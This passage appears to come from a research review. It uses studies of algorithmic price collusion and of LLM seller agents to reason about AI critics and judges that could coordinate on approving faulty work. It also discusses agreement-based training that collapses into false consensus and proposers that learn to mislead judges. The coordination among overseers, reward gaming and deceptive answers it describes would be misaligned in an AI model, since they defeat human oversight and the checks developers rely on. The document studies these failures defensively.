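The basic algorithm goes wrong because it learns only from the prices it charges. If both firms charge 8, each earns 3, and either could earn 5.9 by cutting its price to 7.9. But if the rival was cheaper most of the times an algorithm tried 7.9, those trials earned nothing, and its estimate of what 7.9 earns may be below 3. If so, it keeps charging 8 and never corrects the estimate.

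More exploration should expose such errors. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, show that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, offer further evidence for this and add that more sophisticated algorithms might even compete harder. It is less clear how much exploration would be enough. In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, experimenting randomly for twice as long as the basic algorithm needs to settle had only limited success in lowering prices.

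Separate exploration by each seller may not help much if their errors are linked. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners without memory in a simple game. Each has $2 and either keeps it or invests it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With g = 1.8, each earns $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, it earns $1.80 and the other earns $3.80. Each learner would earn more by keeping its money, whatever the other does, but they still invest much of the time.

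This happens in a cycle. While both learners invest, one that occasionally tries keeping the money earns 3.8, so its estimate of the value of keeping rises. Eventually one learner switches to keeping, and the other soon follows. Both now earn 2, and because they keep the money in most rounds, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely try investing during this phase, so their estimates for investing still reflect the earlier period when both invested. Investing looks better again, and both return to it.

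Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither learner remembers what the other did, so neither can retaliate. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle disappears once the probability of choosing at random reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g), assuming small, frequent updates and two learners that start with the same estimates. The threshold is two thirds for g = 1.8 and about 0.18 for g = 1.2, so the more the pair gains from cooperating, the more often the learners must choose at random to break the cycle. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. Updating the estimates for all actions at the same speed also prevents the cycle.

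Since high prices can arise in these ways, a forced price cut cannot identify the cause by itself. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer and colleagues shows that the same fall and recovery in prices can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. A full test would have to check every possible deviation, which den Boer and colleagues did for a market with two prices.

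### When is the collusion genuine?

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that algorithms sometimes set high prices by mistake, but argue that the high prices in their own work are not mistakes. They call collusion genuine if punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms are only missing chances to earn more. To distinguish the two, they compared different ways for the algorithms to explore in a market like Asker and colleagues', with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2.

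When the algorithms had no memory, high starting estimates again led to high prices. With neutral starting estimates and random exploration, prices almost always fell to 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Adding a memory of the last round made punishment possible, but with random exploration prices stayed competitive as long as the algorithms gave little weight to the future. When they gave it enough weight, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. Algorithms with high starting estimates charged high prices even when they gave the future almost no weight.

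This is good evidence that memory and patience contribute to the high prices in the original experiment, since a general failure to explore should also have raised prices among impatient sellers. But the 17.5% gain suggests that the resulting reactions don't deter every profitable deviation. Calvano and colleagues also concede that it is puzzling that the algorithms learn to punish price rises, although they note that some standard punishment strategies punish price rises too.

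More capable learners may retaliate more selectively. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses neural networks instead of tables and reports high prices supported by behaviour that fits the theory of punishment, in which sellers impose losses on a rival that undercuts them but accommodate moves towards higher prices. The findings about table-based algorithms may therefore not extend to all pricing algorithms.

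Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning can produce either kind of outcome. In their model, sellers remember one round, experiment for a limited time, and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. They stay at a high price forever if two conditions hold when experimentation ends. First, the high price has the highest estimate in the states that matter for the next rounds. Second, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever, which is profit / (1 − δ), or 0.32 / 0.05 = 6.4 in the market described earlier.

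Both conditions depend on what the sellers have learned, which may differ from what undercutting would actually earn. Suppose all estimates start at zero and both sellers happen to charge the high price throughout the experimentation period. Their estimate for the high price rises while their estimate for undercutting stays at zero, so they never try undercutting. Chica and colleagues prove that this has a positive probability. Their lower bound is at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers and 15 prices, but it counts only this one path, so it doesn't measure how often sellers become stuck in this way. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so early chance events can decide which price lasts.

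The estimates for other states determine what would happen after a deviation. If the high price has the highest estimate in every state, the sellers never punish, and their behaviour is an equilibrium only if no seller could gain by undercutting in a single round. If the competitive price has the highest estimate after any deviation, the sellers punish permanently, which is an equilibrium if they are patient enough. The sellers can also return to the competitive price and then raise prices back in steps. Punishment is more likely to be the reason for high prices after longer exploration, because the sellers have tried undercutting many times and learned what follows.

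### Coordination without threats or intent

Researchers on both sides of this dispute accept that some learners settle on high prices without any threat of punishment. None of the algorithms were told to collude or given a way to discuss it. A developer who trains a critic and a judge together therefore cannot rule out harmful coordination just because their messages contain no agreement, or because neither seems able to punish the other.

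This also qualifies the previous section's example of a partly shared reward, where a private bonus for catching faults meant that only a threat of punishment could sustain blanket approval. Overseers that rarely try rejecting faulty work might settle on approving everything without that threat, just as memoryless sellers settle on high prices. Even a bonus large enough to make honest checking better for both overseers could fail if they stop exploring before they discover its value. This is still a hypothesis for language models, because most of their training methods adjust the probabilities of whole responses and do not keep a table of values.

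If incomplete learning is the cause, a developer could apply Asker and colleagues' remedy by calculating the reward an overseer would have earned for the verdict it did not give. This is easy when there are only two verdicts. The remedy would help where each overseer earns more by checking honestly than by approving everything, but not under a fully shared reward, where approving everything already earns the most reward.

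The test with unfamiliar partners is also useful for overseers, but it detects only some kinds of coordination. If critics and judges from separate training runs agree much less often than the original partners did, the original pairs may have relied on a private convention, such as rejecting changes that lack comments. If agreement stays high, that would not show that the overseers are checking honestly, because overseers that approve everything also agree with unfamiliar partners.

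## Do language-model sellers and real markets show the same pattern?

The table-based sellers in the previous section started with no information about markets and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing, and a firm can set it up as a seller with a short prompt. If such sellers also reach high prices, coordination doesn't require long training together, and language-model overseers might already tend to coordinate when they start work.

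### How two language models set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before each round, a seller received its goal, its unit cost, its own notes from the previous round, and a record of prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds. It wasn't told the demand formula or whether its rival was a computer, and it couldn't send messages. The model's weights never changed, so a seller could adapt only through the text it read and wrote.

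The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also instructed the seller to explore many strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive exploration and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. They were much higher under the first prompt, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Under the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. Each seller earned about 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, so the profit index was about 0.55.

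The sellers already knew that undercutting usually sells more, and the second prompt apparently made that fact more prominent. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting usually sells more, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes. Another change that should have lowered prices barely affected them. Sellers whose prompt said that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit charged 1.685 on average, and their notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

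The tendency persisted when the researchers repeated the first prompt with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, with a profit index of about 0.43. But the strength of the tendency varies widely between models. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the first again led to higher prices than the second, though prices were lower overall. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs under the first prompt and 29% under the second, where the mean price was below that level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept prices above the competitive level in over 98% of rounds, while Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost for most of its runs under one prompt.

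### Do these sellers hold prices up by retaliating?

The sellers write notes, so researchers can change a seller's stated plan and see how its price responds. Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early round, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The next price was 0.039 higher than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the notes alone can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the plans influence prices.

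Evidence of actual retaliation is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how much each seller's price followed its rival's price in the previous round. When the rival cut its price by 0.10, the seller's next price fell on average by about 0.01 under the first prompt and about 0.002 under the second. They interpret this as a mild scheme of rewards and punishments. Reactions this small probably wouldn't make undercutting unprofitable. When the two sellers used different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

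### Does it help if the sellers differ?

Firms in a real market may use different software, with different goals and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested such differences one at a time, with ten runs per condition, using a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers settled at a price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. When one seller had instructions to ignore future profits, the average price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price. When only one seller could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above.

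Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learner prevented any stable agreement. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. Model size mattered least. A seller with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion raised prices by 21%, although they took 458 rounds instead of 195.

These results don't show that a difference between sellers lowers prices by itself. Two sellers that both ignored the future charged 1.47, so the mixed pair's 1.62 is close to the midpoint between the two matched pairs. The one seller that ignored the future may simply have pulled the average down. The data experiment has a similar gap, because it didn't test a pair in which both sellers lacked their rival's prices.

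Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested that case in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). In a market like the one Fish and colleagues used, hiding each seller's prices from the other and replacing the detailed history with a summary each roughly halved the rise in prices. Doing both lowered prices further. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely. But the experiment suggests that sellers coordinate less when they have less information about each other, even if both have equally little.

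Prices may also stay harmfully high when sellers differ. When *Fragility* repeated its tests with GPT-5-mini, matched patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. The pair with unequal patience still charged 36% more, and the pair with unequal data charged 42% more. A monopolist would have charged only 31% more than the competitive price.

The effect of adding sellers depends on the benchmark. The study compares prices in every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which puts them 36% above the benchmark with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table uses the competitive and monopoly prices that the study's demand formula implies for each number of sellers.

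| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Rise over competitive price | Share of the gap to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

By this measure, three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and four charged about as much above the competitive price as two did. Five sellers never settled on a price. Their figure is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so it may understate what customers paid. Adding sellers does seem to make coordination harder, but the effect starts at a larger number of sellers and is weaker than the original percentages suggest.

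### Mixing models from different companies

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the effect of mixing more directly by comparing each mixed market with the average of unmixed markets using the same models. Four sellers used the cheapest current Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning set to minimum. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each, for 200 rounds.

In markets where all sellers used the same model, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its sellers charged too much, not because they competed. Their average price of 2.62 was so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that they lost customers.

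| Market | Profit index | Average of the unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest drop was in the market with all four models, where half of the runs ended near the competitive outcome. Even this result is borderline, because it remains significant in only one of Lee's two tests after correcting for seven comparisons. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

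Which models were selling mattered more than how varied they were. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models mostly stopped adjusting. From then on, when a rival had just undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. A high opening price could therefore lead to a lasting high price with little retaliation, much as the memoryless algorithms stayed at high prices without threats.

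Some of these outcomes didn't even benefit the sellers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. They had agreed on the price because they all started there, and none tested whether it was a good one.

GPT sellers instead made prices less likely to settle. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. One unstable model can keep a group from settling, but customers don't necessarily gain from this, as the all-GPT markets show.

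### Evidence from petrol stations and rental housing

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two competing firms rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

This pattern counts against the idea that the software simply estimates demand better, since a better estimate should also help a station whose rival has no software. But it doesn't prove that the algorithms learned to collude. Station owners choose whether to adopt the software, so two neighbours may both buy it in places where margins were about to rise anyway. They may also buy it from the same supplier. If that supplier designed its software to be cautious about cutting prices, the shared design could raise prices without either algorithm learning to coordinate with the other.

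Field researchers usually see only prices and perhaps costs, and they can't force a price cut as researchers do in simulations. Broader data are even harder to interpret. For example, Fish and colleagues cite evidence from Adams and colleagues (2026) that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but both collusion and better demand estimates would produce that result.

Rent-setting software makes the problem harder, because competing landlords may use the same product. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that records of rental transactions contain information on both what rivals charge and what tenants will pay. Suppose two large landlords adopt the same software and their rents rise by 5%. The software may have detected that tenants would pay more, or it may have used each landlord's data to reduce competition between them.

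A fall in demand would be more revealing. A landlord with better estimates would be expected to lower rents to fill empty flats, while colluding landlords might leave flats empty to keep rents up. But this test can mislead, because correlated errors can look like collusion. If the shared supplier's forecast is too optimistic, both landlords will charge too much and have empty flats at the same time.

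Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, so it may not cover algorithms that arrive at high prices independently. It applies more easily to shared software. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, targets the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms, according to the *Fragility* study, which cites the proposed judgment published in 2026. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a senior department official, told companies that saying "The model did it" is not compliance.

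### Overseers built from one model or several

The language-model sellers earned separate profits, and nobody trained them on the results. Their behavior is therefore evidence of how models already act in a repeated task. It doesn't show what training on a shared reward would do.

A critic and a judge built from the same model will probably agree sooner than a pair built from different models, because they start with the same habits. If the model tends to approve code when it's unsure, the two will often approve the same doubtful changes from the start, and a reward for agreement will reinforce this. Models differ in their habits, though. Gemini and Claude, for example, opened at different prices. So replacing a lenient model with a stricter one could matter more than adding a second model.

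A mixed pair may behave differently from the average of its members. DeepSeek sellers earned much more in markets with Gemini than in all-DeepSeek markets, because Gemini's high opening price helped keep prices high across the market. Similarly, a lenient critic could draw a stricter judge towards approval. The judge could also make the critic stricter, but when most code is sound, approval is the easier verdict to match. Adding an erratic overseer might break up the agreement, but it wouldn't find more bugs by objecting at random.

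Using different models may also help less with overseers than with sellers. A seller can gain by undercutting the others, but an overseer with a fully shared reward loses by dissenting, whatever model it runs on. Different models could still share fewer mistakes, although Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

Limiting information by hiding rival prices had a large effect in several experiments, but sellers can sometimes infer what they can't see. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, a seller without access to its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it ended up with 71% of the profit. Overseers would find inference even easier, because if one approves a change and receives the reward for agreement, its partner must have approved too. Hiding the verdicts therefore does little if the overseers are rewarded separately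 for each case, since the reward carries the same information into training.

Repeated training could also make early behaviour permanent. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses a theoretical model in which sellers' language models are periodically retrained. If the system starts close enough to the collusive outcome, larger training batches make it more likely to stay there, because they reduce the random variation that could move it back towards competition. If the same holds for overseers, large batches would make it harder for a few honest rejections to reverse a drift towards approval.

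A developer could test these predictions by giving the same planted faults to one-model and mixed panels, before and after training them to agree. The pricing experiments suggest that one-model panels would reach agreement faster. They are much weaker evidence that mixed panels would end up accepting fewer faults.

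## Do models rewarded only for agreement still give correct answers?

Models rewarded only for agreement often give correct answers at first. In majority-vote training, one model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a higher reward when more of the other answers match it. This training changes the model's weights, unlike the pricing experiments with language models. In some experiments, accuracy at first rises as fast as it does when the reward depends on correct answers. With longer training, accuracy can collapse, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every question.

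### How a vote becomes a reward

Suppose a model answers a question n times. In one version of the reward, an answer that appears k times earns

reward = k / n.

For example, a model answers a question 16 times and says "12" in ten samples, "15" in four and "9" in two. The rewards for these answers are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the average over the 16 samples is 0.47. The reward for "12" is 0.16 above that average, while the rewards for "15" and "9" are 0.22 and 0.34 below it. Training therefore favours "12", even if the correct answer is "15". TTRL's all-or-nothing reward, described earlier, also favours "12".

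After enough updates, all 16 samples give the answer "12". Each then gets a reward of 1, which is also the average, so training on this question no longer changes the model, whether "12" is right or wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push for a question with two possible answers and three samples. If the model gives one of the answers with probability p, the push towards that answer is proportional to

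F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so training tends to reinforce whichever answer is most common at the start. This can still raise accuracy. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, the right answer is the most common, and training can make the model give it almost every time.

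### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote training on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with three separate problem sets and 32 answers per problem, and tested it on other competition problems. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about double its original accuracy. With two of the sets, it matched the peak reached by training on correct answers.

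On the third and largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the agreement reward jumped. A model trained on correct answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every question earns the highest possible reward.

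Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. In its reasoning, the model correctly worked out that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams, and it found the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. All the samples agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

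The model could evidently still solve these questions, but its final answers no longer reflected its reasoning. An overseer that failed in the same way could notice a bug in the code while reasoning and still approve it.

The result depends heavily on the starting model. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues trained on majority votes, only those specialised in mathematics improved reliably. The model in the example improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and a Llama model became less accurate at mathematics while its reward rose. A related Llama model benefited from training on majority votes if it was first trained on worked reasoning, but not if it was first trained on final solutions alone.

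A developer can keep the early gains by stopping training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. The developer then still needs known answers to decide when to stop, though not to compute the reward.

### Why filtering the questions helps

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that writes its own training questions. The model acted as both a proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicted what the program would print. The solver gave 16 answers and was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among those answers, using the k/n formula.

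The task-writer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so it earned more for harder tasks. Accuracy was measured against either the program's real output or the output the task-writer claimed. A filter admitted a task only if its program ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs. With the filter off, every readable task entered training.

The researchers tested seven combinations in both Python and a simple artificial language where every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The table gives the accuracy.

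| Task-writer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
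| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on, but every reward failed when it was off. The filter is itself an outside check, because it runs each program. It gives the solver no information about the right answer, but it ensures that one exists. The 0.67 result therefore shows that rewarding agreement can work on well-posed questions, not that it works without an outside check.

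Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, faulty tasks earned more agreement than clean ones, even though one might expect answers to faulty tasks to rarely agree. This is probably because the solver still works out the real output of a clear task in some samples, and those samples don't match the stock answer. An ambiguous task has no definite output to work out, so fewer samples differ from the stock answer. Without the filter, the agreement reward was close to 1 and true accuracy close to 0 within about 200 steps.

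Checking the task-writer against the real output sped up this collapse in Python. Pu and colleagues argue that a task-writer checked this way produces clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can reach a consensus more easily. This explanation is less certain than the result, since they also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The effect may not be general, because in the artificial language the run with this check ended with higher accuracy than the run without it, 0.38 against 0.18.

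Rewarding the solver for truth failed in Python for a different reason. Without the filter, the task-writer produced programs whose output changed from run to run, for example because it depended on random ordering inside Python. The recorded output was only one of several possible ones, so matching it was weak evidence that the solver had reasoned correctly. In the artificial language, where outputs cannot vary, solvers rewarded for truth stayed near their starting accuracy.

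When the filter admitted 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test barely changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the filter admitted 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. Even then, a broader average over several tests remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watches only a general score could miss that an overseer no longer performs its own task.

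### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority votes can work nearly as well as training on correct answers, even though the votes are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. At typical batch sizes, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage, and the overall damage depends on whether many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

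Suppose 100 wrong votes each cause an error of size 1. The total error is 100 if they all point the same way, but only about √100 = 10 if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. The useful part of the updates shares a direction across questions, so in a large batch it outweighs unrelated errors but not shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards on a fixed set of responses and comparing the direction of the resulting update with that of truth-based training. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Majority voting scored 1.00. Flipping about 20% of the correct rewards at random also gave a score of about 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the score was −0.13, meaning the update went slightly against truth-based training.

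This similarity at individual steps does not make the two kinds of training equivalent over time. After 20 steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on majority votes had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 24 percentage points, and training on correct answers had raised it by 26. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose only from 0.747 to 0.772 with majority-vote training, compared with 0.845 with correct answers. Majority-vote training mainly made single answers match the majority answer the model already gave. The runs were too short to show what happens after a collapse.

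Ding explains how a small shared error can grow until it dominates the answers. Some weights affect the answers to all questions in the same way, for example by making short answers or a particular number more likely. With N training questions, each question gets only 1/N of the updates, so its answer settles more slowly as N grows. Every question updates the shared tendency, so its growth rate does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shared tendency more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

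For two possible answers and three samples, Ding's simulations put the critical number of questions at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / F)).

Here λ measures how strongly the shared tendency affects each question, F is the initial push from the earlier formula, and 0.096 is the largest value F can take. If λ is 0.1, collapse begins at about 500 questions when the model starts by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, and at about 4,500 when it starts at 73%. Above 79%, a small shared tendency dies out in this mathematical model, regardless of the number of questions.

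Ding cites an earlier result by He and colleagues that fits the theory. Their training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In a small neural network, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory underestimated how often individual networks collapsed, so a developer could not rely on the formula to choose a safe number of problems.

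Both explanations suggest that code review is a difficult case for agreement training. A lenient judge's errors are all wrongful approvals, so they have something in common across different changes. Ding's calculation also assumes that half of the questions initially favour each answer. If most code changes are sound, most verdicts initially favour approval, and in the same equations the shared tendency moves towards approval from the first step.

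### Does rewarding rare answers prevent collapse?

Developers can try to keep a model's answers varied by adding a bonus for rare ones. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large the bonus must be. For a single question, they find up to three ranges of strength for the bonus or other encouragement to explore. In the weakest range, the model always settles on one answer. In the strongest, its answers always stay varied. In between, the outcome depends on how varied the answers were at the start.

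Their bonus is c × ln(G/k) for an answer that appears k times among G samples. Near collapse, a typical group with any disagreement has G − 1 matching answers and one dissenter. The dissenter's bonus is c × ln(G), and each matching answer's is c × ln(G/(G − 1)). The difference is c × ln(G − 1). The matching answers also earn 1 for being in the majority, so dissent pays better only if

c > 1 / ln(G − 1).

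For groups of eight, the threshold for the bonus is 0.514 if the developer adds it to the reward before the training algorithm divides by the spread of rewards in the group. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, does this division. If the developer adds the bonus after this division, it must be two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, half of which they chose because the model's most common answer was wrong. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems that had varied answers at the start collapsed onto one answer within 200 steps. With a bonus of c = 0.6, at most 2% did. Adding the same bonus after the division did not prevent collapse.

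With the bonus for varied answers, at least one of 32 answers was correct on 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But single answers were correct only 37% of the time, compared with 48% without the bonus. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 answers, the bonus raised accuracy after majority-vote training from 52.6% to 56.9%, still below the untrained model's 60.3%.

A bonus that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in the single-question model, it preserves the order of the answers by frequency, so the most common answer stays the most common. If overseers received such a bonus, it would reward a rare rejection whether or not the code was faulty. This could keep some rejections in the record for auditors to examine, but it wouldn't make them more accurate.

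### Copies of one model and separate overseers

In these majority-vote experiments, the votes come from copies of one model, not from separate overseers. An update that makes "0" more likely does so for every copy at once, whereas separately trained overseers would each have to learn the same convention. Also, no copy is assigned to find faults in another's answer. The experiments therefore show that rewarding agreement can produce uninformative agreement, but not that separate agents learn to collude. They are more directly relevant when a developer trains one model as both critic and judge.

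Training with several different models comes closer to joint oversight. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) rewards each model in a group for matching the group's vote, and gives more weight to models that answer consistently. This helps if consistent models are more often right, as the paper finds. But a model that had learned to always give the same answer would also be consistent, so it would gain influence over the others' rewards.

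Training a model on its agreement with other models is not always better than training it on its agreement with itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the two by training only on answers that matched the vote. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, agreement with other models raised accuracy on one test by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for agreement with itself, but both methods lowered accuracy on the other two tests. For a 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with itself raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.0 points, compared with 8.5 for agreement with other models. Training on filtered answers is less prone to drift than a long run in which the votes keep changing with the model.

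Another approach is to compare answers across different wordings of a question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), ordinary majority-vote training led to sharp declines in three models, while training with rephrased questions stayed stable. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on the wording. But a model that answers 0 to everything also gives the same answer to every wording, so the method still rewards collapse, even though it makes it less likely.

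The early gains in mathematics may be harder to reproduce with overseers, because a verdict has only two possible values. A right answer with 40% of the samples can win the vote only if the wrong samples are split among different answers. If a judge rejects a subtle bug in 40% of its samples, the other 60% all approve it and win the vote. Majority-vote training would then make the judge even less likely to reject the bug.

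## Does an opposing critic stop a proposer from misleading the judge?

A judge can approve faulty work even when it isn't rewarded for agreeing. Training that rewards a proposer for answers the judge accepts may teach it to write wrong answers that look right. This only requires the judge to make mistakes, while collusion also requires the judge to take part. A critic that gets more reward when the proposer fails could help, because it has an incentive to point out faults.

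### What happens without a critic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school maths questions and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and accepted or rejected each. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

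After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length before it answered. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same method and data, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The gap therefore grew because Zhou rewarded the judge's approval, not because of the training method.

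If A is the proposer's accuracy, the gap is

acceptance rate − A = (1 − A) × false acceptance rate − A × false rejection rate.

Accepting a wrong answer widens the gap, and rejecting a right one narrows it. The false acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − A, where A is the model's accuracy. The model started with an accuracy of 0.209, which set a limit of 0.791, and training brought the gap close to that limit, at 0.735.

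The gap can be small even when the judge misses many faults. When Zhou let the model reason on a related set of problems, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.086, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. If 10% of code changes are faulty, the gap can't exceed 0.1 even if the judge approves every faulty one. A developer would learn more from the false acceptance rate.

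Training doesn't always find the judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose well above accuracy in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why a panel of judges didn't help

Zhou also gave the answers to judges from other model families, which were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

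| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers, averaged over three runs. Correlated errors explain only a small part of this failure. If the three judges had erred independently at the rates in the last column, all three would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

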